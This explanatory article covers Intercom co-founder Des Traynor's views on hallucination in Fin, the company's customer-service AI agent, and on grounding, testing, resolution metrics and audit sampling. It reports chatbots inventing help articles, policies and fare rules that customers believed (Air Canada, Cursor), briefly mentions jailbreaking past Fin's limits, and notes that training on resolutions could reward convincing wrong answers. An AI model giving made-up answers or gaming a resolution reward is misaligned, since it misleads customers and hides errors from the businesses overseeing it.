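# Des Traynor on reliability, hallucination and trust when AI agents talk to customers

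## Who Des Traynor is, and the wrong answer that nobody notices

Des Traynor is an Irish software entrepreneur and one of the four founders of Intercom, which sells customer service software to businesses. Its best-known product is now Fin, an AI agent that answers a business's customers by itself, in chat or by email, and can take actions such as issuing a refund. Fin runs on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that write replies by predicting likely words. Traynor has talked at length, mostly on podcasts, about what can go wrong when an LLM answers customers and no person checks the reply. He also sells Fin, so he has a stake in how buyers judge that risk.

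Contrary Research, an investor's research service, traces Intercom to a one-way chat tool that the founders had built into their previous product, Exceptional, so that business owners could write to their users. They sold Exceptional to Rackspace in 2011 and put the money into Intercom. Traynor wrote around 90 blog articles of start-up advice to make the young company known. By the time LLMs arrived, Intercom already had a support bot on the market, Resolution Bot, which matched each question to an answer that people had written in advance.

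OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 31 January 2023, Intercom (2023) announced a set of writing tools for support staff, built on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. destinationCRM's *Intercom Launches Fin Customer Service Bot* (2023) reported the launch of Fin, built on OpenAI's newer GPT-4, on 14 March. Only a limited group of businesses could try Fin before its general release in June. Fin 2 followed in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that month that Intercom had switched from OpenAI to its competitor Anthropic.

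On 12 May 2026 the company renamed itself Fin, after its agent, and kept the name "Intercom" for its helpdesk software. A month later Salesforce (2026), the American business software firm, announced an agreement to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. The Irish Times' *Salesforce to buy Irish-founded tech firm Fin for $3.6bn* (2026) describes the deal as among the biggest sales of an Irish-founded technology firm. The purchase closed on 10 September 2026. Traynor was chief strategy officer when the agent launched and still leads research and development, according to the company's history on the Fin website.

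### How an LLM comes to make things up

An LLM writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. It uses the text so far, including the customer's question, to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, Intercom published a podcast with Traynor and Fergal Reid, who led machine learning at the company when Fin launched. Reid said in it that most of an LLM's training is "just to predict the next token".

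Nothing in that loop checks facts. When the training text covers a subject well, the most likely words are often true, and Reid noted that answers on subjects well covered in Wikipedia were improving. But the model writes just as fluently about subjects on which its training text has little or nothing. The result is usually called a hallucination, a plausible statement that the model has made up or that its sources do not support.

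The training text barely covers many customer support questions, because each business has its own settings, prices and rules. For example, Reid had asked the model how to reset two-factor authentication (the second proof of identity at login, such as a code on a phone) in Intercom's own software. The answer looked excellent, with clear steps, a tidy web address and a reference to a help article. But the steps were wrong, and the model had invented the article and its address.

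A model can also give a wrong answer even when it has the right article. Reid gave Traynor an example in Intercom's *Conversation starter* on the day the company announced Fin. Suppose a help article lists some times when something can happen, and a customer asks about another time. The model may treat the list as complete and answer that it can't happen then. Reid said most of the errors they had seen from Fin were like this, "fairly reasonable, but still wrong".

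### "Dark matter"

Traynor worries most that nobody finds out about these errors. He made the point most fully in a 2023 interview with Jan-Erik Asplund of the research firm Sacra, *Eoghan McCabe & Des Traynor, CEO and CSO of Intercom*, when Fin was still in testing. (An editor's note there dates the general release to 13 June.) Intercom had built a chatbot on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and had watched it hallucinate. Traynor explained that when a support bot gives a wrong reply, the customer can't tell, having asked because they didn't know the answer. The business never learns that the conversation took place, because none of its staff were involved, a situation he described as "dark matter" and "dangerous".

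Traynor had already made this argument in the December 2022 podcast, before the product was finished, calling the problem the "unknown unknown." The end customer does the wrong thing, nobody but the bot was there, and the bot cannot detect that it made the answer up. At that point he used the argument as a reason not to let an LLM talk to customers at all.

Resolution Bot made mistakes too, but when it misread a question, it sent an answer that somebody at the business had written and approved for a different one. Reid's team advised businesses to begin each answer by naming the problem it solved ("To reset your account, do the following"), so that a customer who had asked about something else would see the mismatch and blame a stupid bot. An LLM composes its reply to fit the question, so the customer no longer gets that warning. Intercom's *Introducing Fin*, which Reid wrote for the launch,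 similarly explained that the old bot sometimes gave an irrelevant answer, while the new one might sometimes give an incorrect one.

Taken literally, Traynor's last step goes too far. Chat software keeps transcripts, and the company now says on the Fin website that it logs every conversation for audit. So a business can find a wrong answer if somebody opens the transcript and knows the right answer, but nobody has a reason to open it. When a support worker answers instead, at least one employee has read the exchange, and a colleague who takes over the case will read it again.

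The middle step also holds better for some errors than for others. Invented instructions for resetting a login fail on the first try, and the customer comes back annoyed. A false "no", as in Reid's example of the list, gives the customer nothing to try, so they give up on something they could have had and may well leave the chat satisfied with the quick answer.

### Two hundred people a month

In 2024 Traynor gave an example of the problem to Guy Podjarny, founder of the software company Tessl, in the podcast episode *Intercom Co-Founder on AI Autonomy, Adapting Dev to LLMs*. If a business has 100,000 conversations a month and its agent hallucinates in 0.2% of them, 200 people a month get a wrong answer. Some of them follow the instructions in it, and neither they nor the business knows it is wrong. Traynor made up the 0.2% and said Fin's rate was lower, but he didn't give the real one.

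An error rate of one conversation in 500 gives little comfort, because the errors are very hard to catch by spot checks. A manager who reads 100 transcripts chosen at random has only about an 18% chance of finding a wrong one, and would need to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance. Even then, the manager has to recognise the error in a reply that reads as smoothly as the correct ones.

How much 200 wrong answers matter depends on the business. The company had about 25,000 customers in December 2022, and Traynor divided them roughly into two groups. Some, such as certain banks, probably could not tolerate a single wrong answer, while others would happily accept one in exchange for faster support. Reid thought that a 1% chance of hallucination ruled the technology out in a lot of fields, but he expected accuracy to climb from 90% to 99% and then 99.9%, and at some point to become good enough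 for part of the customer base. On this view, each business has to judge how much harm its own wrong answers do, which is hard because it has not counted the ones that nobody noticed.

### Why support staff got the tools first

The argument also helps explain the order of the company's releases. Traynor told Podjarny that by the Monday after ChatGPT came out, the company's engineers had started on tools for the inbox, the screen where support staff read and answer messages. About 20 people from outside the AI group joined the work, and the first tools were out in about seven weeks. They could summarise a long conversation, make a draft friendlier or more formal, rephrase it, or turn a few notes into a full reply.

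Traynor called this the lower-risk place to begin. A bad summary is "not a fatal outcome", because the support worker who asked for it sees it and can correct it. A terrible answer that goes out automatically without anybody knowing is far more dangerous. In Intercom's *Our grand experiment with GPT and generative AI*, from early 2023, Reid told Traynor that the feature for expanding notes worked well on general questions, but could make things up when the reply depended on how a particular business worked, and staff had to edit that out.

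Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, as Reid had said in December. Traynor had imagined a program that gave doctors diagnoses that were right 70% of the time, with a quick test to confirm each one. Reid answered that somebody would have to study whether doctors did better with the program than without it, because a tired, overworked doctor might accept an appealing wrong answer. Traynor agreed that people can trust such a system too much. A support worker at the end of a shift could make the same mistake, and the invented sentence would then reach the customer under a human's name. For support, Reid suggested showing the source article beside the draft so that the worker could compare the two.

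Intercom started with the staff tools partly out of caution, but also because they were what it could build with GPT-3.5, which was good at reworking existing text but poor at indicating when it had no answer. When the company announced the tools in January 2023, it told customers who wanted ChatGPT to answer questions directly that hallucinations were "still too big a problem".

Six weeks later it announced Fin. The main change in between was GPT-4, which made things up much less often in the company's early tests. In a launch statement carried by KMWorld, Traynor said this improvement in accuracy justified a bot that could face customers. The company had moved quickly for one with this worry. In the interview with Asplund, Traynor said of the bet on AI as a whole that there was no opportunity "to play it slow, to be cautious". The company did warn buyers in the launch announcement that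 the chance of an untrue answer was "not zero", and that businesses for which any such risk was unacceptable might prefer to wait.

### Two wrong answers that came to light

Two well-known cases at other companies show what happens when someone does notice such an answer. The first is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but its reply linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket and claimed the reduction as the chatbot had described, and Air Canada refused the claim because of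 that policy.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, but if they follow it, a business would owe money for wrong answers it has never seen. The exchange took place before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case is much better evidence about liability and customers' trust in a bot than about LLMs.

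In the second case, an AI system did invent something. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to support and received an email signed "Sam", saying that each subscription covered a single device. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where other programmers, many of whom work on several machines, said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote that Cursor had no such policy and that the reply had come from an AI support bot. A change to login security had caused the logouts. Cursor refunded the user and began to label AI replies in its support emails.

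Both cases follow Traynor's first two steps closely. The answers were wrong, and the people who received them believed them. Cursor's false rule was all the more convincing because it seemed to explain the logouts. Both businesses learned of the error from outside, one through a refund claim and the other through a public thread. By Traynor's argument, it is unusual that they found out at all. Moffatt had a screenshot, a loss he could put a figure on, and the patience to pursue a claim for more than a year. Cursor's users had a forum where they could compare notes. A customer who loses twenty dollars to a wrong answer, or who never discovers the loss, brings no claim and starts no thread, so cases like these can't show how many errors stay hidden. To estimate that number, a business would need people who know the right answers to check a large random sample of its own transcripts.

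## How Fin was limited to a company's own knowledge

Because wrong answers are so hard to find afterwards, the company's first safeguard was to limit the sources Fin could use to write its answers. This is usually called grounding. The software gives the model a set of documents and has it answer from those, not from what it learned in training. For Fin, the documents were the help articles in each business's own knowledge base.

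### One question, step by step

A week after the launch, Intercom held a webinar, published as *Customer support just got smarter*, that demonstrated a bot for a made-up holiday-rental firm called Staybnb. Emmet Connolly, who led product design, gave the example of a guest who asks about bringing pets.

Before the guest types that question, the business points Fin at its help center and the software copies in the articles. This took minutes at the time and needed, in Reid's words, "basically no training". When the question arrives, the software looks for the relevant text. Traynor told Podjarny in the Tessl interview that his company already had a vector search engine from an earlier product. Vector search turns the question and each passage into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It can therefore match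 a question about a dog with an article headed "Pets".

The model receives the question and that text and writes a reply. Connolly stressed that the guest gets a direct "yes" or "no" rather than a passage copied from the article. If the guest then asks "how many can I bring?", the model takes this to mean pets, because it also has the earlier messages.

Reid's team wrote separate prompts (instructions to the model in ordinary language) for separate jobs in the conversation. One got the customer to ask a question, another clarified a vague question, and another checked whether the reply fully answered it. Reid wanted to use the model only as a "building block", since a module with one narrow job is easier to control. Intercom used GPT-4 and the ChatGPT programming interface in parallel to balance accuracy against cost, according to KMWorld's *Intercom unveils AI customer service bot built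 with GPT-4 technology*. The resulting bot was slow, and Intercom warned in the launch announcement that waits of ten seconds or more were not uncommon.

Every answer came with a link to its source article so the customer could check it. The link helps most when Fin has picked the wrong article. If the guest asks about pets and the link leads to a page about swimming pools, the mismatch is obvious, much as it was with Resolution Bot. The link helps less when Fin has misread the right article, because the guest has to open the page, read it and spot the difference, which is the work they came to the chat to avoid. Air Canada's chatbot also linked to the correct policy, and Moffatt relied on the chatbot's version anyway.

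### Why Fin declines to answer

Reid said that if a customer asked Fin who the 22nd president of the United States was, it would reply that it was only there to answer support questions about the business. GPT-4 could have answered easily. Fin also would not answer a question about the business if the answer wasn't in the knowledge base, even if the model had picked it up from the internet.

Fin was limited to a company's own knowledge partly for accuracy, since nobody at the business has checked what the model learned elsewhere. But Reid spent as much time on the risk of embarrassment. Customers will ask a support bot about competitors, and without this limit it will repeat whatever is on the internet about them. A business would not want its staff to discuss competitors with customers that way either.

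The drawback is that Fin can't use anything that support staff know but have never written down. Traynor's example in the webinar was a policy on when to reissue an API key, a code that lets one program connect to another. If staff had picked up the policy from each other "by osmosis", Fin would not infer it. He said the new bots "don't know things you don't tell them", and advised support teams to prepare for them by documenting what they knew.

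The same design explains why a business can change an answer by editing an article. The software supplies the article's text again for each question, because the model has not memorised it. If Staybnb cuts its limit from two pets to one, guests should get the new number almost immediately. With Resolution Bot, a business could mark an answer as wrong and enter a better one. With Fin at launch, it had to make the article clearer, and Reid's team found that many articles needed this. When they tested Fin on a public help center they didn't know well, they many times thought it had hallucinated, only to find its answer in the article.

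These limits guide the model but do not erase what it learned in training, so a user can try to get the model to ignore them, which is known as jailbreaking. Reid said in the launch podcast that this was probably still possible, though he thought it would take "a determined hacking attempt". Such a user can embarrass the business with a screenshot, but this has little to do with Traynor's main worry, because someone who has just tricked a bot is unlikely to follow its advice in good faith.

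### Why the launch waited for GPT-4

Resolution Bot had been on the market for more than four years and worked well for businesses that had written its answers, but some never wrote them. Those businesses could use Fin without doing that work, though they had to accept that it might give a wrong answer where Resolution Bot would have given an irrelevant one. The company kept Resolution Bot available alongside Fin, especially for requests that needed an action, such as cancelling an order.

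That was not a good exchange with GPT-3.5. "We could just never get it to know when it doesn't know something", Reid said. Grounding requires supplying the model with documents and also getting it not to answer when they don't cover the question. GPT-4 was the first model that Reid's team could get to do this often enough, which he called "a real game changer".

Traynor gave Podjarny a similar account. The company began to hear in January 2023 that GPT-4 was coming, and he called the model "the big unlock" because the engineers could prompt it to keep hallucinations down. The project then grew to perhaps a hundred people. So the company may already have known that a better model was coming when it told its customers at the end of January that hallucinations were still too big a problem.

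### Where "10x" came from

In the written summary above the launch podcast, Intercom said, "We've reduced hallucinations by about 10x, building constraints that limit Fin" to questions about the business. A buyer would conclude that Intercom's own guardrails around the model had cut hallucinations to about a tenth.

Reid used the number differently in the conversation itself, to compare GPT-4 with earlier models. His team's first impression was that it hallucinated "maybe 10 times less, something like that". He acknowledged that this was a rough estimate. The company had developed benchmarks for Resolution Bot over years, but the new technology was months old, and the team was keeping a spreadsheet of its failures. They tried GPT-4 on questions that no article covered, for instance, or that were close to an article's subject but not the same. Traynor asked whether they had "torture tests"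 for this, and Reid replied that they were "not that far along".

So the figure is an estimate of how much better GPT-4 did on cases the team had collected because models got them wrong. Such a collection tends to overstate a newer model's improvement, because it was built from the older model's failures. Reid also didn't give a rate before or after. A tenfold drop could be from 20% to 2% or from 2% to 0.2%, and only the second would be low enough to interest a cautious bank.

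The constraints probably reduced hallucinations, because a bot that declines most questions outside its articles has fewer chances to make things up. But Reid did not compare Fin with and without them, so "10x" can't show how much they contributed. The launch announcement's claim that Fin was above the accuracy bar "required by many businesses" was vaguer and safer.

### The right article, read wrongly

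When the company warned at launch that the chance of an untrue answer was "not zero", it was referring mainly to misreading. Reid described how a model can mistake a list of examples for a complete list, and Traynor restated the problem using refunds. Suppose a Staybnb article about when it refuses refunds gives two examples: the guest cancelled on the day of arrival, or the guest broke the house rules. A guest who left early because of noise asks for a refund. The model finds that neither example fits and replies that the guest is entitled to one. But Staybnb meant the two cases only as examples and never promised to refund everyone else.

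This example ends in a false "yes" rather than the false "no" in Reid's, and the business has promised money it did not intend to pay.

Grounding does little to prevent this kind of error. The search found the right article and the model used nothing else. The link leads to the passage that the model misread, but a hopeful guest may well read it the same way. The surest fix is to add a sentence to the article saying that the list is incomplete and that staff decide other cases, though somebody has to notice the ambiguity first. Reid expected businesses to spend the next few years finding such passages in their help centers, and said that the company had tried to make Fin conservative where an article was unclear.

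### When the articles are out of date

An article can also be clear but wrong. In 2024, Podjarny asked Traynor how much Fin's success depended on the knowledge base. Traynor said that in "the most common experience an unhappy Fin customer has", the business hands over its articles, Fin replies "as if the knowledge base was true", and the business realises that the articles are years out of date. The support team had known but had never had time to fix them. He said Fin "deifies" the content it receives and ranks it above its own general intelligence.

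Before Fin, support staff made up for outdated help articles. A worker who knew that the price had gone up last spring would ignore the old page and tell the customer the new price, so the page could stay wrong for years without doing much harm. Fin doesn't know about the change, so it repeats the old price to everyone who asks. Traynor thought businesses maintained their code better than their knowledge base, which can "sit on a shelf".

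Blaming the buyer's documents for the most common complaint is convenient for a seller, and he gave no numbers. But his account follows directly from the design, because a bot built to rely on the articles over the model's general knowledge will do so even when the articles are wrong.

It also affects how to interpret any hallucination rate. A reply that faithfully repeats an outdated article has a source, so it is not a hallucination by the usual definition, and a business could have a rate of zero and still misinform customers. These errors are easier to find than invented ones, though, because the same question brings the same wrong reply each time, and anyone at the business who knows the current policy can find the mistake in the article without reading transcripts.

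### The design since then

Fin now has many more parts. An undated case study by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a version built with Anthropic's Claude models that had 15 to 20 components, each paired with a language model suited to its task. Some decided whether Fin could answer the question, and others wrote the reply, checked its facts or compared it with the business's policies. Traynor said that Fin could now also suggest missing knowledge for the business to add. This partly addresses the problem of unwritten rules, because when Fin can't answer a question, it suggests an article for the business to write.

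The company has since trained its own models. According to the podcast Chain of Thought, it had been spending $250,000 a month on GPT for a single summarising task, and saved almost all of that by adapting Qwen, a much smaller model that anyone can download and modify. Fin's replies to customers now come from Apex 2.0, a company model trained further on data from Fin's use.

Fin's *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability* describes how the software now handles a customer's message. It first checks the message for safety and relevance and refines it for search. One specialised model then retrieves possible sources, and a second scores them and picks the best. Apex 2.0 writes an answer from those or decides that the question needs a person. A last step checks whether the answer is accurate and safe enough to send.

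That last check addresses the weakness of the 2023 design, which left customers to compare the answer with its source. It should catch a web address or a step that appears in none of the articles. It is less likely to catch the refund error, because that requires detecting a faulty inference from a real passage, and a second model may misinterpret the list just as the first did. An outdated price would easily pass the check, since the answer matches the source.

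For old content, the company relies on the scoring step, which ranks outdated or doubtful sources lower. This helps only when a newer source exists, because a five-year-old article still comes first if it is the only one on its subject. Fin now searches more than articles, including past conversations and connected systems. A connected system can supply today's price or the status of an order, which no article could. A past conversation is less reliable because it records what one worker told one customer, perhaps as an exception.

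The company states that Apex 2.0 produces 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. Like "10x", this figure is relative and comes without an underlying hallucination rate, so a buyer can't work out from it how many wrong answers to expect. But the claim is more modest than "10x", and it compares two named models.

### Do better models still need the articles?

The leading models of late 2026 know far more than GPT-4 did, which raises the question of whether all this machinery is still as necessary. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a relevant test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions on 42 subjects are meant to measure both what a model knows and whether it recognises what it doesn't know. The test deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Most tests reward right answers without penalising wrong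 ones, so a model does best on them by always guessing.

The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of declining or answering in part, out of all those it did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% in November 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test, was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

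Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40, or about 24 questions, while the second gives wrong answers to 4% of them, or one or two.

Knowing more does not stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-largest share of questions correctly, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but still guessed on most of the ones it missed. Training can lower the guessing rate. In September, on the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

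The test gives the models no documents, so its results indicate what could happen if a business let a leading model answer its customers without any, not how often errors occur in customer support. Fin's replies come from Apex 2.0 in any case. Staybnb's rule on pets is in no model's training data, and a model that tends to guess would probably make up a plausible one. A model given the right article doesn't need to guess. If the article is missing, the outcome again depends on whether the model replies that it has no answer, which Reid's team could not get GPT-3.5 to do.

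## How the company tests Fin, and the price of caution

Before letting a model talk to customers, the company checks, among other things, whether it admits when it has no answer. Traynor said in the 2024 Tessl interview that staff first test a new model internally on hard scenarios, then try it on a limited share of real conversations.

### The torture test

Traynor calls the internal scenarios the torture test, and said there were "genuinely hundreds" of them. Each has an outcome that most people would agree on. They test, for example, whether Fin would recommend Tessl's competitors if Tessl used it, attempt a question meant for the most senior support staff, or make up an answer when it doesn't know something. The test is expensive, so the company runs it only with good reason, such as the release of a new model.

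Easy questions would not distinguish between models. Traynor said that if he and Einstein sat an arithmetic test, he would look as smart as Einstein, and likewise every model can explain how to reset a password. He contrasted the password request with one from a customer whose account is in their husband's name but charged to their own card, and who also needs to change the address.

According to Reid, the company had nothing this developed at launch, and buyers had to do some of the testing themselves. In its launch post, Intercom promised a tool that would let a business import its help center and question the bot by hand.

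A pass shows that a model behaves well in situations someone at the company has thought of. It can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the scenarios are deliberately hard and not a random sample of customers' questions.

Traynor said many competitors skip this step and plug in each new model as soon as it comes out. He took that as a sign of immaturity, since any engineer can change which model a product calls. He also doubted that young AI companies in general, some of which he had seen up close as an investor, had enough "discipline or hygiene" about what they released to real customers. He named no firm, and he was talking about rivals, but leading models differ widely in how often they guess, which supports his point.

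### Trials on real conversations

A model that passes the torture test goes live gradually. The company runs an A/B test, which sends some conversations to the new model and some to the version already in use, then compares how many each resolves. Traynor said the company had run about 50 of these tests on Fin. In October 2024 Paul Adams, Intercom's chief product officer, said it had run more than 120, in the launch talk published as *Meet Fin 2*.

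Live trials catch problems that test scenarios miss. Traynor said the team that designs the chat window could damage Fin's results without touching its code, because a different introduction changes what customers type. He gave an example in *Your support rep is also trapped in this call*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems with the writer Patrick McKenzie. In 2023, customers would write a full account of a payment problem, notice the bot's icon and switch to "Payment issue. Human please."

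These trials can also mislead. Reid told Bronsdon (2026), in *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*, that slower replies raise the resolution rate, perhaps because customers think the bot has done more work. A slow model could therefore beat a fast one without giving better answers.

Traynor also sketched how the company might approve a change. If it has been live for 30 days, nobody has complained and resolutions are up 4 percent, the company would "ship it". But by his "dark matter" argument, a month without complaints is weak evidence that the answers were right, so the company has to use the torture test and separate hallucination checks to find invented answers.

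### The change to Claude

The company moved Fin from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude in October 2024. *Irish-founded unicorn Intercom is ditching ChatGPT for Anthropic’s Claude* (Hogg, 2024) credited the torture test, which Claude had passed "with flying colors". Traynor's explanation in the article is closer to a live comparison. He said there was no single example on which the other model failed, and that the company had looked at millions of answers to see which model resolved the highest percentage. Reid likewise told Bronsdon about an A/B test on several million interactions. Neither account gives the scores. The company probably used the torture test to decide which models to consider and the resolution rate to choose between them.

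Hogg also attributed Fin 2's average resolution rate of 51% to the switch. But Adams said the rise from 23% took 18 months of hard work, and Reid credited most of Fin's improvement since launch to the search and ranking software around the model. Later figures support Adams and Reid, because resolution rates differed by only 3.5 points across the models the company compared. VentureBeat published that comparison in March 2026. The company's own Apex 1.0 model resolved 73.1%, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%.

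The company did not switch completely, either. OpenAI says its later GPT-4.1 model runs key logic in Fin Tasks, a part of the product that carries out jobs for customers. To choose a model for that work, the company counted a task as complete only if the model succeeded in all five runs. This standard is strict, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

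### What caution costs

Traynor told Podjarny that controlling hallucinations "can often suppress our resolution engine". The software checks whether each answer has enough support to send, but the check is imperfect. A stricter setting blocks more wrong answers, but also more right ones that look doubtful.

In an invented example, a business has 100,000 conversations a month. On a cautious setting, Fin resolves 50,000 of them, including 100 in which the customer accepts a wrong answer. On a looser setting, it resolves 60,000, including 1,000 with a wrong answer. Loosening the setting therefore raises resolutions by 10,000 and accepted wrong answers by 900.

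The overall error rate among resolved conversations rises from 0.2% to about 1.7%, but among the 10,000 extra conversations it is 9%, because the cautious setting had already resolved the easy questions. Adams reported a similar pattern from the company's A/B tests. Harder questions brought more errors, and changes that raised the resolution rate often raised the hallucination rate too. He said the company had to keep hallucinations level or reduce them, even if that meant resolving fewer conversations.

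Suppose also that each conversation costs the business $5 when a person handles it and $0.99 when Fin resolves it. The looser setting would save about $40,000 a month, or roughly $45 for each extra error. A shop whose wrong answers usually cost it a $10 refund would save money overall, while a bank probably would not. The company also has a stake in the choice, since it would earn $9,900 more a month on the looser setting and would be paid for the wrong answers too.

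A better model can resolve more conversations and also hallucinate less. According to the Fin website, Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. The company still has to choose how cautious to make the new model, but it has better options.

### A second model as checker

Fin's *An Actor-Critic Approach to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes an attempt to remove false statements without discarding the whole answer. One model writes a reply, and a second checks each sentence against the source articles and returns any unsupported ones with its reasons. The first model then tries again. After three failed rounds, the software passes the question to a person.

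The company tried this on 148 known hallucinations. It removed the false statement in 75% of cases and escalated 19%, mostly because the articles did not contain an answer. In the other 6%, about nine cases, the first model reworded the false statement and the checker let it through.

Most of the 148 were obvious inventions, such as a reply saying a login code would arrive by text message when the article said email. But the checker also caught a reply saying that a connection to another product had no extra fee, when the articles didn't mention fees. This is close to the misreading Reid described at launch. A second model can therefore catch some mistakes of this kind, though the experiment has no separate success rate for them.

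The result probably overstates how well the checker works, because the company used the checker itself to find some of the 148 cases, which made errors it misses less likely to be included. The experiment also used only bad answers, so it can't show how many good answers the checker would block, the drawback that worried Traynor.

### The published figures

Fin's average resolution rate has roughly tripled since launch, by the company's own count.

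| Date | Average resolution rate | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 23% | Intercom |
| October 2024 | 51% | Intercom |
| Late 2025 | 67% | Complex Systems |
| March 2026 | 67% | VentureBeat |
| Later in 2026 | 76% | Fin |

The starting point is a little uncertain, as Bronsdon gives 30% at launch. The figures are also averages, and rates vary widely between businesses. In 2024, Adams showed rates ranging from the 20s to about 86%. The businesses using Fin and the work it can do have also changed, so the table does not track the same customers with the same questions. Still, a rise this large probably reflects a much better product.

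The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The company announced Fin 2 with "a 99.9% accuracy rate", but in his talk Adams mentioned only a very low hallucination rate. A later product page, *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent*, gives 99.9% as Fin's "industry-low hallucination rate". Taken literally, that would mean 99.9% of Fin's answers contain a hallucination. The company presumably meant 0.1%, which is not the same as 99.9% of answers being right.

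Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* gives a lower response accuracy, 95%, for Fundrise, a property investment platform. This figure and the 99.9% figure could both be correct if they measure different things, but over 100,000 answers, 99.9% accuracy leaves 100 errors and 95% leaves 5,000. Fin's own buyer's guide, *AI Customer Service Agent Accuracy*, puts the factual correctness of leading agents at 95% to 99%, which is a safer range for a buyer to plan with.

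More recent claims compare one model with another. VentureBeat reported that Apex 1.0 produced 65% fewer hallucinations than Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the company measured both Apex models the same way, Apex 2.0 hallucinates about 29% as often as Sonnet 4.6. Like the "10x" figure, these comparisons don't give the actual hallucination rate.

### When a conversation counts as resolved

All the resolution rates depend on the company's definition of a resolution. According to Sher's help page about billing, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Fin has to give an actual answer. The resolution is confirmed if the customer then replies with something like "Ok thanks", and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. An earlier version of the page called these "hard" and "soft" resolutions.

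The company therefore counts a customer's silence as success. According to its help page, it charges when a customer is frustrated with an answer and just leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates. The company cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. A customer who phones or starts a new chat instead doesn't meet that condition.

A customer who believes a wrong answer will usually leave the conversation, so it counts as resolved. It may even count as a confirmed resolution, because people say thank you for answers they have no reason to doubt. If Air Canada's chatbot had been sold on these terms, its false answer to Moffatt would probably have been billed as a resolution.

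The company criticises a similar measure when others use it. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* objects to "containment", the share of conversations that never reach a person, because it counts a customer who gets a vague answer and leaves. Assumed resolutions can include the same customer, though the company's definition is somewhat stricter, since it excludes greetings, unanswered clarifying questions and conversations in which the customer asked for a person.

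In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on the company's user forum, bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of their business's support requests. Fin had taken part in 40, and the software marked 16 (40%) as resolved. By the poster's count, Fin had not solved nine of those 16, which leaves seven, or 17.5% of the 40. One unhappy customer's small sample can't correct the company-wide average, but it shows how far the "resolved" label can be from a support worker's judgement. The company had recently announced that it would not charge for a conversation if a staff member replied after Fin. In reply to the post, it said the announcement was a mistake and withdrew it.

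The company has a partial check on this. Reid told Bronsdon that its main goal is hard resolutions, and that the ratio of soft to hard resolutions should stay roughly constant when the model changes. If only soft resolutions rise, the new model may just be making more people give up. The comparison would not reveal a model that gives more convincing wrong answers, because those answers can raise both kinds of resolution.

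Traynor and McKenzie discussed Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target. Traynor's example was call centres where staff pick up the phone and drop the call to shorten their average handling time. Resolutions are a target too, because the company charges by them and uses them to choose models. According to VentureBeat, it also trained Apex 1.0 on real resolution outcomes, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of what earns a reward. The training was meant to teach the model to recognise customers who were still frustrated. But a customer who believes a wrong answer isn't frustrated, so without a separate check on the facts, such training could reward wrong answers.

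### How many answers an audit needs

The company's Fin buyer's guide recommends auditing at least 200 replies for claims that no source supports, and gives a benchmark of under 1% for advanced systems.

Even a perfect result on 200 replies can't show that an agent meets the benchmark. If the agent's true error rate is 1.5%, each randomly chosen reply has a 98.5% chance of being correct, and the chance that all 200 are correct is 0.985 to the 200th power, or about 5%. Finding no errors therefore gives 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would get all 200 right about 13% of the time.

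If none of the replies checked is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is about three divided by the number checked. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 replies, and showing one below 0.1%, which the 99.9% claim implies, takes about 3,000. A single error among those 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%. Checking 3,000 replies at two minutes each would take one person 100 hours.

A smaller audit can still expose a poor agent. In the invented example, the looser setting has an error rate of about 1.7%, so a random sample of 200 resolved conversations would include at least one wrong answer 97% of the time. But a reviewer who only compares each reply with its source, as the guide suggests for hallucinations, will miss wrong answers that come from outdated articles.

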